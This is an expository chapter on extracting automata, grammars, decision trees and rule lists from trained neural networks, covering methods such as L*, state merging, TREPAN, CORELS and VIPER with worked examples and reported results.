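In Zhang's proof, the missing examples would show which points can share a state. An analyst who has the network can obtain them by running it on more strings. In learning theory, asking for the label of one string is called a membership query. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole automaton and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong. Angluin proved in 1987 that an algorithm called L*, which uses both kinds of query, can find the exact automaton in polynomial time. L* builds a table of answers and revises it after each counterexample.

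Neither kind of query is enough by itself to learn automata efficiently. Suppose an automaton accepts only one string of n bits, like a password. A learner that can only ask whether the automaton accepts a given string may need to try nearly all 2^n of them. A learner that can only make equivalence queries could go through all automata in turn until one is confirmed, as University of Warsaw lecture notes explain. But Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved without assuming P ≠ NP that no method using only equivalence queries can finish in polynomial time.

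A search that uses both kinds of query can need few of them. According to the University of Oxford lecture notes *DFA learning*, filling the table for an automaton with m states and s input symbols takes at most m²(1+s) membership queries, and processing counterexamples of length up to n takes about m·log₂ n more. For the bracket machine, with counterexamples of up to 100 symbols, this comes to about 150 queries, compared with 139 billion possible tables. Although the bound is polynomial, a machine with 10,000 states and ten input symbols, the size needed for the sum of the last five digits, could take more than a billion queries.

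We can answer a membership query by running the network, but we cannot confirm this way that a proposed program matches the network on every input. How hard it is to check for a match depends on the program's language. A computer can compare two automata by running them side by side and visiting each pair of states they reach together. If one automaton has six states and the other has two, there are at most twelve such pairs.

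No procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, ignores its result and then prints 0. Q is equivalent to a program that only prints 0 if and only if P stops. A procedure for deciding equivalence would therefore decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav say in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) that comparing an automaton with a recurrent network is probably intractable. They use the network's hidden states to look for counterexamples and check each one on the network, so every counterexample they report is real. But failing to find one does not prove that the automaton and the network agree.

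Random testing is simpler. If a program is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, 459 random inputs will reveal an error with 99% probability. But important inputs can be much rarer than 1%. Only about one in 1,900 random strings of 40 brackets is balanced and at most four deep. An automaton that rejects everything would pass a test on 459 of these random strings almost four times out of five, even if the network classifies every string correctly.

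Access to internal values can save far more work than extra examples. Suppose the program is one of the about 53 million expressions of length 9 in the language above, and that it contains a subexpression of length 5. If the analyst finds where the network stores the subexpression's value, they can split the search into two. One search is for an expression of length 5 that gives the stored value, among 6,304 candidates. The other is for the rest of the program, with the stored value treated as a third variable, among 12,528 candidates of length 5. The two searches cover fewer than 19,000 candidates in total. The saving depends on the network computing the value and on the analyst recognising it, and a real network may store it only approximately or spread it over many units.

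A network can also make a program easier to find, even when the aim isn't to explain the network. Chaudhuri describes two systems, PIRL and VIPER, that produce programs for choosing an agent's actions. Both first train a network by trial and error, then search for a program that imitates the network's choices. Training the network takes care of the long-term planning, and the network's choices give the program search labelled examples to work from.

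### Ways to search

The simplest method is enumeration, which generates programs in order of length and tests each one. A bottom-up version combines small expressions into larger ones. A top-down version starts with an empty program and fills in one part at a time, so it can discard an unfinished program once it is clear that no completion will work. Types also reduce the number of programs to generate. If "greater than" accepts only numbers, the search can skip programs that apply it to true/false values.

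If enumeration has tried every expression up to length 9 without success, the analyst knows that the language contains no program that short for the behaviour. Genetic programming, which keeps a pool of programs and repeatedly changes and recombines them, can reach longer programs, but when it fails, a short program may still exist. *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search* (2021) describes the choice as one between searching all of an incomplete space and searching part of a nearly complete one.

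Constraint solving can also prove that no program of a given size fits the examples. For an automaton with six states, the analyst creates one true/false variable for each possible transition and others for the state that each example reaches after each symbol. The constraints require one transition for each state and symbol, and the right output for every example. A solver then finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that there are none. Ruling out one combination of transitions can rule out many of the 139 billion possible tables at once, so the solver does not have to check each table individually. The problem is still NP-hard in the worst case, and more examples mean more constraints.

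An analyst can also relax the program so that gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, can adjust it. The relaxed program computes a weighted mixture of addition, subtraction, multiplication and comparison instead of choosing one of them. Training changes the weights, and the analyst then keeps the operator with the largest weight. This avoids listing every combination of operators, but training may stop at a poor solution, and replacing the mixture with a single operator may change the outputs. Friedman and colleagues use a related method, the Gumbel relaxation, to train transformers that can be converted into programs.

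NEAR, another system that Chaudhuri describes, combines gradient descent with top-down enumeration. It fills each gap in an unfinished program with a small neural network and trains it. The error that remains after training is an estimate of how well the program could do once complete. A sufficiently flexible network can imitate whatever code might fill the gap, so if even the network does badly, the search can leave that unfinished program for later. However, an unlucky training run can make a promising program look bad. On video data of mice, NEAR found a short program for recognising when one mouse was sniffing another. Its accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a recurrent network.

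Language models can propose whole programs, which the analyst tests against the network. Chaudhuri expects this to work well when the program follows familiar patterns, but in his 2025 survey he still considers finding programs with an entirely new structure a hard open problem. Extraction carries the added risk that a model may propose the textbook algorithm for a task when the network uses a different one that gives the same outputs. Testing the proposals for behavioural fidelity takes little compute, but if none passes, the analyst has learned little about whether the language contains a suitable program.

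For a small language, it makes sense to enumerate programs first, since even an unsuccessful run gives a lower bound on the program's length. Solvers suit automata and other programs with a fixed number of parts. Gradient descent and language models become more attractive when there are too many possible programs to check them all.

### Learning the language

Library learning derives some of the primitives from programs that a search has already found, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them all. Chaudhuri's example is DreamCoder, which starts with a few basic primitives and a collection of tasks. DreamCoder searches for programs that solve the tasks, finds fragments that recur in the solutions, and adds them to the language as new primitives. It also trains a neural network to guide the next search. It then returns to the tasks with the larger language and can solve some that it couldn't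 before.

In one of Chaudhuri's examples, one text-editing program replaces every full stop with a hyphen and another replaces every hyphen with a comma. Their shared part is a procedure that replaces one given character with another. DreamCoder can find shared parts in programs that look different, because it can rewrite the programs into equivalent forms before comparing them. On tasks based on physics equations, it started with general list operations and arithmetic and built procedures for adding vectors and computing dot products.

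The gain comes from the same tradeoff as in the counting example. Suppose a fragment contains six operators and takes one argument. As a new primitive it takes up one symbol, so each use saves five. Its definition takes about six symbols, so there is a net saving from the second use onward. Every later search has slightly more candidates at each length, but programs that use the fragment are five symbols shorter. In the language above, five symbols change the number of candidates by a factor of about 100,000.

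Later systems change how the library grows. Stitch searches for useful fragments from the top down instead of rewriting programs, and Chaudhuri reports that it is several orders of magnitude faster than DreamCoder. LaSR uses a language model to guide a search for formulas and to learn concepts that help the search. HOUDINI, an earlier system, adds small trained neural networks to its library. This would be a poor fit for extraction because the resulting program would still contain parts nobody can read.

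Library learning needs a collection of related programs, so it is of little use to an analyst with one network and one task. It is more promising for extracting programs from many small networks. Even then, a fragment that recurs in the extracted programs may come from how the search writes programs rather than from a component the networks share. The analyst could test this by intervening on each network to check whether it has an internal value that matches the fragment's output.

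## Extracting a finite automaton

To turn a recurrent network into an automaton, an analyst has to decide when two hidden states count as the same state. Van Rossem and Saxe merged hidden states in their parity network only when their values were identical. Many networks never repeat a hidden state exactly, so under this rule the number of states would keep growing. To avoid this, the analyst can group nearby hidden states and read the transitions off the groups, or ignore the hidden states at first and compare only the network's outputs, as Angluin's L* algorithm does.

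### Grouping nearby hidden states

In 1996, Omlin and Giles divided the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. Their method starts in the box that contains the initial hidden state, feeds in each symbol and records which box the network reaches. Every new box becomes a state of the automaton, and the first hidden state found in a box fixes its output and transitions. With q = 2, there are at most 256 boxes for 8 units, as in their networks, and about 10^15 for 50 units. Weiss and colleagues ran this method on networks with 50 to 500 units per layer that had learned ten-state automata, and it did not finish within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and could process almost no strings of length 1,000.

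Clustering instead fixes the number of groups. The k-means algorithm sorts a sample of hidden states into k clusters, each around its own centre. Each cluster takes the most common output among its members and, for each symbol, the most common next cluster. Merrill and Tsilivis tried this with k = 20 on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven small regular languages over two symbols. It found the right automaton for six of them. The seventh contains the strings made of a block of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, where any block may be empty. On that language, the extracted automata agreed with the network on only 57% of test strings.

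Merrill and Tsilivis's own method, state merging, does not need the number of states in advance. It first builds a tree with one state for every prefix of a sample of strings and labels each state with the network's output. It then merges two states if they have the same output and their hidden states satisfy

cos(h₁, h₂) > 1 − κ

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and κ is a small tolerance. Merging creates loops in the tree, so the machine can process strings longer than any in the sample. A final minimisation step removes duplicate states. Minimisation alone would not be enough, because it preserves every output, including the tree's wrong outputs on strings outside the sample.

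With 300 sample strings and a tolerance of κ = 0.01, state merging recovered the exact automaton for the first six Tomita languages in every run. For the seventh, it did so in three of five runs, and average agreement was 99.6%. Too loose a tolerance does more harm than too strict a one. On the language of repeated "ab", κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. A very strict tolerance left many redundant states, but minimisation reduced them to the correct two.

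Extraction also became easier when Merrill and Tsilivis kept training a network that already scored 100%. On the sixth Tomita language, they needed far fewer sample strings to extract the automaton after 20 passes through the training data than after 2. They tentatively suggest that further training pushes the hidden units towards their extreme values, which brings hidden states with the same role closer together. An analyst who controls the training can therefore try training the network for longer before concluding that an automaton is the wrong target.

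### Running L* on the parity network

L* keeps an observation table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the network's output on the prefix followed by the suffix. If two prefixes have rows with different entries, they must lead to different states, as in the test that counts distinguishable prefixes. If the entries are all the same, L* treats the prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a suffix that separates them.

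For parity, the table starts with the empty prefix as its only state and the empty suffix as its only column. The network outputs 0 on the empty string. L* also tests each one-symbol extension of the state, and the network outputs 0 on the string 0 and 1 on the string 1. A table is closed when every extension has the same row as some state. This table is not closed, because no state has the same row as the string 1. L* therefore makes 1 a state and tests its extensions, 10 and 11.

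| Prefix | Role in the table | Output with no suffix |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | State | 0 |
| 1 | State | 1 |
| 0 | Extension | 0 |
| 10 | Extension | 1 |
| 11 | Extension | 0 |

The table is now closed, so L* builds a hypothesis automaton from it. Reading 0 leaves the automaton in its current state. Reading 1 moves it from the state for the empty prefix to the state for the prefix 1, and then back, since 11 has the same row as the empty prefix. This is the two-state parity machine, and building it took five membership queries. If the network computes parity correctly, no counterexample exists and L* is finished.

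Suppose instead that the network can count 1s only up to two, so it wrongly outputs 0 on 111. The five queries give the same answers as before, so L* proposes the same machine. That machine outputs 1 on 111, which makes the string a counterexample. In the machine, 11 and the empty prefix lead to the same state, but when a 1 is added to each, the network outputs 0 on 111 and 1 on 1. L* therefore adds the suffix 1 as a new column.

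| Prefix | Role in the table | No suffix | Suffix 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | State | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | State | 1 | 0 |
| 11 | New state | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Extension | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | Extension | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | Extension | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | Extension | 0 | 0 |

The row of 11 no longer matches the row of either old state, so it becomes a third state. The new machine distinguishes strings with no 1s, one 1, and two or more 1s. It describes the faulty network exactly, although it does not compute parity correctly.

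Some versions of L* also require the table to be consistent, meaning that any two state prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is appended to both. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) defines both closedness and consistency. The version above always meets the second condition because its states all have different rows.

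L* cannot propose an automaton with more states than the smallest correct one. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) explains L* using the Myhill–Nerode theorem. By this theorem, each state of the smallest automaton corresponds to a group of prefixes that no suffix can separate. L* starts with few states and splits one only when it has found a suffix that separates two of its prefixes, so every split is necessary. This lets it avoid the NP-hard problem of finding the smallest automaton for a fixed set of examples.

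### Checking a hypothesis against the hidden states

The example assumed the counterexample 111 without showing how to find it. A learner can look for counterexamples by random sampling, which *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes as the usual replacement for an equivalence query. But sampling guarantees only that the machine is probably right on most strings from the sampling distribution. Weiss and colleagues instead use the network's hidden states to decide which strings to try.

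Their method maintains a second automaton next to the L* hypothesis. The method divides the space of hidden states into cells and explores them as Omlin and Giles did, but it starts with a single cell and adds more only when necessary. It feeds each string to both automata and pairs the cell that the string reaches with the hypothesis state that it reaches. Two kinds of conflict can occur.

- The network's output on a string differs from the hypothesis's output. The string is then a counterexample, and L* revises its table.
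- One cell is paired with two different hypothesis states. Because the hypothesis is minimal, some suffix separates those two states. The method appends this suffix to the strings that led to the cell and runs the network on the results. If the hypothesis is wrong about any of them, that string is a counterexample. If it is right about all of them, the network does treat the strings differently, so the cell is too coarse and the method splits it.

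On the correct parity network, the empty string and the string 1 both start in the single cell, but the hypothesis puts them in different states. The empty suffix separates them, because the network outputs 0 for the empty string and 1 for the string 1. The hypothesis predicts the same outputs, so the method splits the cell. If the new boundary puts all the "even" hidden states on one side and all the "odd" ones on the other, a second exploration finds no conflict and the method accepts the hypothesis.

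The same procedure could wrongly accept the two-state machine for the faulty network. If the hidden state after 11 falls into the "even" cell, the pairing looks right, so the method does not explore that cell again and never runs the string 111. If 11 has its own cell, exploration continues from there and finds the error. Weiss and colleagues reduce the risk of early acceptance by making the first split much finer than the later ones. It cuts along the ten hidden units that differ most, which creates up to 1,024 cells. Each later split adds one cell, using a support vector machine (a standard classifier) to draw a curved boundary around the hidden state in question. The method also starts with one accepted and one rejected string so that it doesn't stop at a one-state machine.

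L* extraction can still accept an automaton too early, but every state in the final automaton corresponds to a difference in the network's behaviour on actual strings. A large L* automaton is therefore evidence of complicated behaviour in the network, unlike a large automaton built from a poor grid of boxes.

### The 2018 results

Weiss and colleagues tested two common recurrent designs, the GRU and the LSTM, with two layers each. They trained GRUs with 100 units per layer on the seven Tomita languages, and the method recovered the correct automaton from every one in under two seconds. They also generated random automata with five or ten states over alphabets of three or five symbols, trained 54 networks on them, and allowed 30 seconds for each extraction. For 36 of the 54 networks, the method finished with an automaton for exactly the language the network was trained on.

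Most of the other extractions ran out of time, but the last hypothesis was usually accurate. For the GRUs trained on ten-state automata, most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. Average agreement with the network was at least 99.8% at every tested length, including 1,000 symbols. But one LSTM extraction stopped too early, at a two-state machine that fitted the network poorly.

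Balanced brackets were a harder test because random strings are almost never balanced. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU and an LSTM on brackets with letters scattered among them, nested up to 11 deep, and limited each extraction to 400 seconds. The automata from their method recognized balanced brackets up to depth 8 and agreed with the networks on 99.98% of the training strings. L* with random sampling reached depth 2 for the GRU and depth 3 for the LSTM, with 87% and 94% agreement. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced automata that only roughly recognized balanced brackets to depth 3 and accepted some unbalanced strings.

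Near the end of the GRU extraction, the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. Three other networks had many such errors despite 100% accuracy on both training and test data.

| Training language | Network | Last automaton within 400 seconds | A string the network wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | LSTM | 134 states; near chance on the training strings | `25.net` |
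| Digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters anywhere | LSTM | 118 states; at least 99.9% agreement | `aca11` |
| Lists in the JSON data format, without nesting | GRU | 441 states; 100% agreement on the strings tested | `[S,,` |

The email network was trained on 40,000 strings, yet it accepted an address with no @ sign. The search found that counterexample in 1.6 seconds, while random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds.

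Ordinary test accuracy can miss a network's errors, as the digit network shows. L* proposed the intended seven-state automaton after 9.5 seconds. The method then searched for another 85 seconds before it found that the network accepts `aca11`, which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. The intended automaton and the 118-state one both agree with the network on every training string, but only the larger one reflects the network's errors.

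### When an automaton suits the network

An automaton is a good choice when the network distinguishes few states and the analyst wants exact answers about the extracted program. For example, the analyst may want to know whether a 134-state email automaton ever accepts a string without an @ sign. A two-state machine recognises strings with no @, so comparing the two machines means checking at most 268 pairs of states. This check answers the question for strings of every length, but only for the automaton. The analyst still has to run any violating string on the network. Even if the automaton accepts no such string, the network may accept one that the extraction missed.

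The choice of target also depends on the type of recurrent network. Merrill and Tsilivis cite theory and experiments in which simple recurrent networks and GRUs behave like finite-state machines, while LSTMs can learn to count. They suggest that a counter automaton, which adds an integer that can go up and down, is a more suitable target for LSTMs. An automaton can also be an intermediate step, as in MIPS, where the final output is a Python program.

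When the target language cannot express the behaviour, the automaton keeps growing as the extraction considers longer strings, as does the number of distinguishable prefixes. If the network is counting, the new states also form a regular chain. For majority, a 1 moves the machine one state to the right and a 0 moves it one to the left, until it reaches the end of the chain. The balanced-bracket extractions followed this pattern, since almost every counterexample made L* add one level of nesting to its automaton. A network for brackets nested at most four deep would also produce a chain, but longer counterexamples would not extend it past depth four.

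A chain may still describe the network correctly. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) cites a proof that a recurrent network with fixed numerical precision can handle brackets only up to some fixed depth. For such a network, the chain gives the limit accurately but takes many states to describe what one counter does. A language with a counter would probably not have helped with the email network, whose automaton grew to 134 states while remaining almost useless on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent that network.

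With several kinds of bracket, the number of states grows much faster with depth than it does with one kind, because each state has to record which kinds are open and in what order. For two kinds, depth four takes 31 live states and depth ten takes 2,047. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) reports the same exponential growth with depth for a wider class of nested grammars. In these cases an automaton exists for every fixed depth, but it soon becomes too large to read as the depth increases.

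### Weighted automata

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, so an automaton that only accepts or rejects strings cannot describe it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, extract automata that give each state its own next-symbol distribution. Ordinary L* would fail here because a recurrent network can produce a slightly different distribution after almost every prefix, and L* would make each one a separate state.

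Their version of L* therefore uses a tolerance t and treats two probabilities as equal if they differ by at most t. If t = 0.1 and three prefixes give the next symbol probabilities of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first doesn't match the third. The rows of the table no longer fall into natural groups, so the algorithm has to choose a grouping. It forms rough clusters and splits them until each symbol leads from a cluster to only one next cluster. It then splits them again until all the members of a cluster match each other, and finally restores the condition that each symbol leads to only one next cluster.

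One drawback is that the number of states now depends on the tolerance and on how the algorithm groups the prefixes. Small errors can also accumulate. If the network gives every symbol in a 100-symbol string a probability of 0.50 and the automaton gives each 0.55, every step is within tolerance, but the automaton's probability for the whole string is almost 14,000 times the network's. The algorithm checks its hypotheses by sampling, so it can miss rare disagreements.

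Spectral learning is an alternative that extracts a more general kind of weighted automaton by applying matrix decomposition to a table of the network's probabilities. This automaton can be in a weighted combination of states, so processing a symbol takes a matrix multiplication instead of a table lookup, and its outputs need not be valid probabilities. Weiss and colleagues report that their deterministic machines often predicted the next symbol better than spectral ones extracted from the same networks. A deterministic machine is also easier for a reader to follow because it is in one definite state after every prefix.

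### Context-free grammars

Yellin and Weiss infer the rule that generates the growing chain of automata from the chain itself. A context-free grammar is a set of rewriting rules that may refer to themselves, so it can describe nesting of any depth. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb generate ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. An L* extraction from a network for this language may first propose an automaton that accepts only ab, then one that also accepts aabb, then one that also accepts aaabbb. Their algorithm compares successive automata, isolates the piece each one adds and records where it was attached. From these additions it infers that another ab may always go between an a and its b, and it turns this rule into a grammar.

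In practice, sequences of automata contain mistakes from the network or from intermediate stages of L*. Yellin and Weiss discard any piece that appears only once, which removes many of these mistakes but also some genuine rules. They trained small LSTMs on 15 languages and recovered a correct grammar for ten, a partly correct one for another and a wrong one for four. Three of the failures involved alternatives in the same place, such as "ab or cd". L* had added them in separate steps, and their algorithm could not combine them into one rule.

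No algorithm can decide in general whether two context-free grammars generate the same strings, so grammars can't be compared exactly by pairs of states, as automata can. The algorithm's intermediate language also covers only some context-free languages, and the grammars it produces can be longer than necessary. For two kinds of brackets, it produces 12 rules when four are enough.

The grammar may also differ from the network. Yellin and Weiss want it to generalise to unlimited depth, and they propose using it to correct the network, whose accuracy falls on deeply nested strings. This makes sense if the aim is to recover the intended language. But as a description of the network, a grammar that handles those strings correctly has lower behavioural fidelity than a bounded automaton that fails at the same depth as the network.

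### Transformers that skip the states

A transformer can reproduce an automaton without moving through its states in order. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call such a solution a shortcut if the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. One kind of shortcut works by combining transitions. In parity, each 1 stands for "flip" and each 0 for "keep". Two neighbouring flips combine into a keep, and a flip followed by a keep combines into a flip. Each later layer combines the previous layer's results in pairs, so ten layers are enough for 1,024 symbols. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate every finite automaton this way, with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length.

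Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. For parity at a given length, a single layer can carry out the RASP program's count-and-remainder method. More generally, the Krohn–Rhodes theorem shows that automata can be broken down into simple components. For a large class of automata, called solvable, these components are counters that wrap around and memory cells that inputs can reset. Liu and colleagues use this decomposition to build transformers whose depth depends on the number of states but not on input length. An automaton that tracks every possible reordering of five objects is not solvable, and no constant-depth transformer can simulate it unless a widely held conjecture about circuits is false.

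Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds such shortcuts, which the proofs show exist. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols labeled with the correct state at every position. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. This includes parity, on which Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed even at eight bits. The state labels at every position and the choice of the best run may explain the difference.

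The learned solutions generalized poorly. On parity, accuracy dropped when the share of 1s moved away from one half, and errors depended on how many 1s a string contained. A network that counts the 1s and has learned "odd" or "even" separately for each familiar count would be expected to fail this way. Accuracy also fell on strings longer than those in training, while an LSTM made no errors in either test. Liu and colleagues restored step-by-step solutions by training the transformer to write out intermediate states and favour recent positions. In a model that simulates a walk along a bounded line, they found attention heads that locate the most recent contact with either end, as in one of their constructions, but they do not claim to have identified the full algorithm in their trained models.

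When a transformer uses a shortcut, an automaton can match its outputs perfectly and still misdescribe how it computes them. The transformer may output the right state at position 50, but it does not use that output to compute the state at position 51. Overwriting the final layer at position 50 therefore changes the output there but no later outputs, whereas changing the automaton's state after 50 symbols affects what follows.

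### Automata from transformers and language models

Adriaensen and Maene applied the 2018 method to transformers. They treated the activations just before the output layer as the hidden state and extracted Moore machines, automata whose states can carry any label instead of only "accept" or "reject". They trained one-layer transformers on 10,000 strings, each 32 symbols long, to predict the current state of a target automaton. Across six star-free languages, including brackets nested at most one or two deep, the method recovered the exact target from 17 of 18 networks, each time in 0.3 seconds or less. On parity, the transformers failed to generalise beyond the training length, and the extracted machines agreed with them only about half the time near the end of 100-symbol strings.

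Even when the extracted automaton matches the target exactly, it can miss the transformer's errors on long strings. For a walk along three squares, the method returned the target automaton every time, but the transformers disagreed with it on 5% of the last ten positions. The transformers made these mistakes at lengths the exploration had not reached. The extracted automata were more useful for checking how people train and score such models. Adriaensen and Maene found that transformers trained only on valid strings do not represent the reject state, and that a common score, which counts only how many valid strings a model accepts, can be perfect when the model has learned the wrong language.

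*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first approximates the transformer with a continuous-state machine and then applies L* to that machine. According to Adriaensen and Maene, the intermediate machine is a recurrent network trained to imitate the transformer. The final automaton's states then correspond to regions of the recurrent network's state space, so even if the automaton's outputs matched the transformer's perfectly, this would reveal nothing about the transformer's activations.

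A transformer can be converted exactly into an automaton, but the result is not readable. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that a special kind of automaton can reproduce, bit for bit, any floating-point encoder-decoder transformer, apart from its final conversion of scores to probabilities. Each step of this automaton corresponds to an attention or MLP sublayer instead of an input symbol, and its state stores all the numbers at a position. With 32-bit numbers and a width of only 16, the state takes up 512 bits, which allows more than 10^154 possible states.

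L* also needs many more queries when the alphabet is a language model's vocabulary. The observation table has an extension row for every pair of a state and a symbol, and each row takes one query per suffix. For a ten-state machine, that means 20 extension rows with two symbols but 500,000 with 50,000 tokens. An analyst can restrict the inputs to a few tokens that matter for the task, such as two brackets, but the resulting automaton describes the model only on strings of those tokens.

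## Extracting a decision list

Many networks take all their inputs at once, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results, and give one answer. They have no changing state for an automaton to represent, so a decision list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules, is often a more natural target.

### Rules and exceptions

In a decision list, the first rule that applies gives the answer, and a default at the end covers every remaining input. Rivest compares such a list to a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come before the general rules.

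Suppose a small network labels each word in a text as a person's name (1) or not (0), and this list reproduces its answers:

```
1. if the word is in lower case               → 0
2. if the word before it is "Dr" or "Ms"      → 1
3. if the word is the first in its sentence   → 0
4. if the word is a month or a weekday        → 0
5. otherwise                                  → 1
```

Take the sentence "Dr May arrives in June". For "May", rule 1 does not apply because the word has a capital letter. Rule 2 applies, so the answer is 1, and the list never reaches rule 4 even though May is a month. For "June", the first three rules do not apply and rule 4 gives 0.

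Rule 4 is an exception to rule 5, and rule 2 is an exception to rule 4. The order of the rules keeps their conditions short. If every rule had to be true by itself, rule 4 would have to exclude words that follow a title, and rule 5 would have to require a capitalised word that is neither first in its sentence nor a month or weekday. A long list whose answers alternate would need many such extra conditions.

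A decision list, also called a rule list, is closely related to a decision tree. A tree starts with one test, and each result leads either to another test or to a leaf, which gives the answer. Every path from the top to a leaf can become a rule, so a tree with 100 leaves becomes a list of 99 rules and a default. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that lists whose rules contain up to k tests can express strictly more than trees that are k tests deep.

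An M-of-N rule holds when at least m of its n conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} replaces three ordinary rules: "a and not b", "a and c", and "not b and c".

### Growing a tree from queries

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree by querying a network. It needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on other opaque classifiers. It proceeds as follows:

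1. Run the network on its training examples and replace the original labels with the network's answers. The tree starts as a single leaf.
2. Choose the leaf with the largest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf.
3. Generate new inputs that satisfy every test on the path to that leaf, and run the network on them, until at least 1,000 examples are available.
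4. Find the single test that best separates the network's answers. Then try to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, which turns it into an M-of-N test.
5. Leave a node as a leaf once it is very likely that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

In step 2, a leaf that receives 20% of inputs with 70% fidelity scores 0.06, so it comes before a leaf that receives 50% of inputs with 95% fidelity, which scores 0.025. Ordinary tree learning has few training examples left near the bottom of the tree, and step 3 addresses this weakness.

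Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks and compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns trees directly from the data.

| Task | TREPAN's fidelity | Accuracy: network | Accuracy: TREPAN | Accuracy: C4.5 | Tests in tree: TREPAN | Tests in tree: C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
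| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Some of the tests in the TREPAN trees are M-of-N tests, which combine several conditions, so counting tests makes these trees look simpler than they are. On promoters, the TREPAN trees contained 23.8 conditions on average, compared with 11.2 for the C4.5 trees.

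The promoter task also shows why accuracy is a poor substitute for fidelity. The tree is only three points less accurate than the network, but they disagree on 14.3% of test inputs. Because there are two possible answers, the tree is right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of inputs. These cases raise the tree's accuracy, but they are errors if the tree is meant to describe the network.

TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it can use some of its 15 tests on unrealistic inputs, such as a two-year-old with an adult's weight.

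### Proving that no better list exists

TREPAN chooses one test at a time, so when its tree is large or inaccurate, a better tree may still exist. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, which finds the best possible list for a given sample and proves that it is the best. "Best" means the lowest value of

R = (share of examples the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

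With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct more than 0.5% of the examples to improve the score.

CORELS builds lists from the top. Later rules can't change the answers earlier rules give, so a partial list's errors remain however it is extended. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the best complete list so far has R = 0.20. If the first three rules of another list already get 18% of the examples wrong, its R will be at least 0.18 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.21, so CORELS discards every list that starts with those three rules. When two partial lists contain the same rules in different orders, CORELS keeps only the more accurate one. Once it has examined or discarded every list, the best one found is optimal.

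One test was to predict which of 6,907 people in a Florida county would face a new criminal charge within two years. CORELS could choose from about 122 conditions, each with one or two tests. A typical result was:

```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male               → yes
if age is 21–22 and prior crimes are 2–3      → yes
if prior crimes are more than 3               → yes
otherwise                                     → no
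```

CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and took about a minute to prove that it was the best. The search takes much longer when the best list is longer. On data about police searches for weapons, Angelino and colleagues lowered λ, the penalty for each rule, from 0.04 to 0.0025. The best list grew from two rules to between six and ten, and the running time rose from 0.6 seconds to about 27 minutes.

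The lists for the Florida data were right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that courts use. This doesn't show that the lists describe how COMPAS works, because two yes-or-no predictors with these accuracies could agree on as few as 32.5% of cases.

CORELS learned from records of what people did, without a network. To use it for extraction, an analyst can replace the recorded outcomes with a network's outputs, so that the error becomes one minus the fidelity. The proof of optimality then puts an upper limit on the fidelity of lists of a given length. If the best score is R = 0.25 with λ = 0.005, no list of up to five rules built from those conditions can have more than 77.5% fidelity on the sample. Searching for longer can't raise that limit, so an analyst who needs higher fidelity must allow more rules or different conditions.

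### Trees that imitate an agent

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER, the system mentioned earlier that imitates a network trained by trial and error to collect rewards. It turns the network's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state, into a decision tree:

1. Play several games and label every state with the action the network would choose. The network plays the first round and the latest tree plays the later ones, so the data include states that the tree reaches through its own mistakes.
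2. Add these states to the earlier ones and draw a sample in which the important states appear more often.
3. Fit a tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
4. Repeat, and return the tree that performs best.

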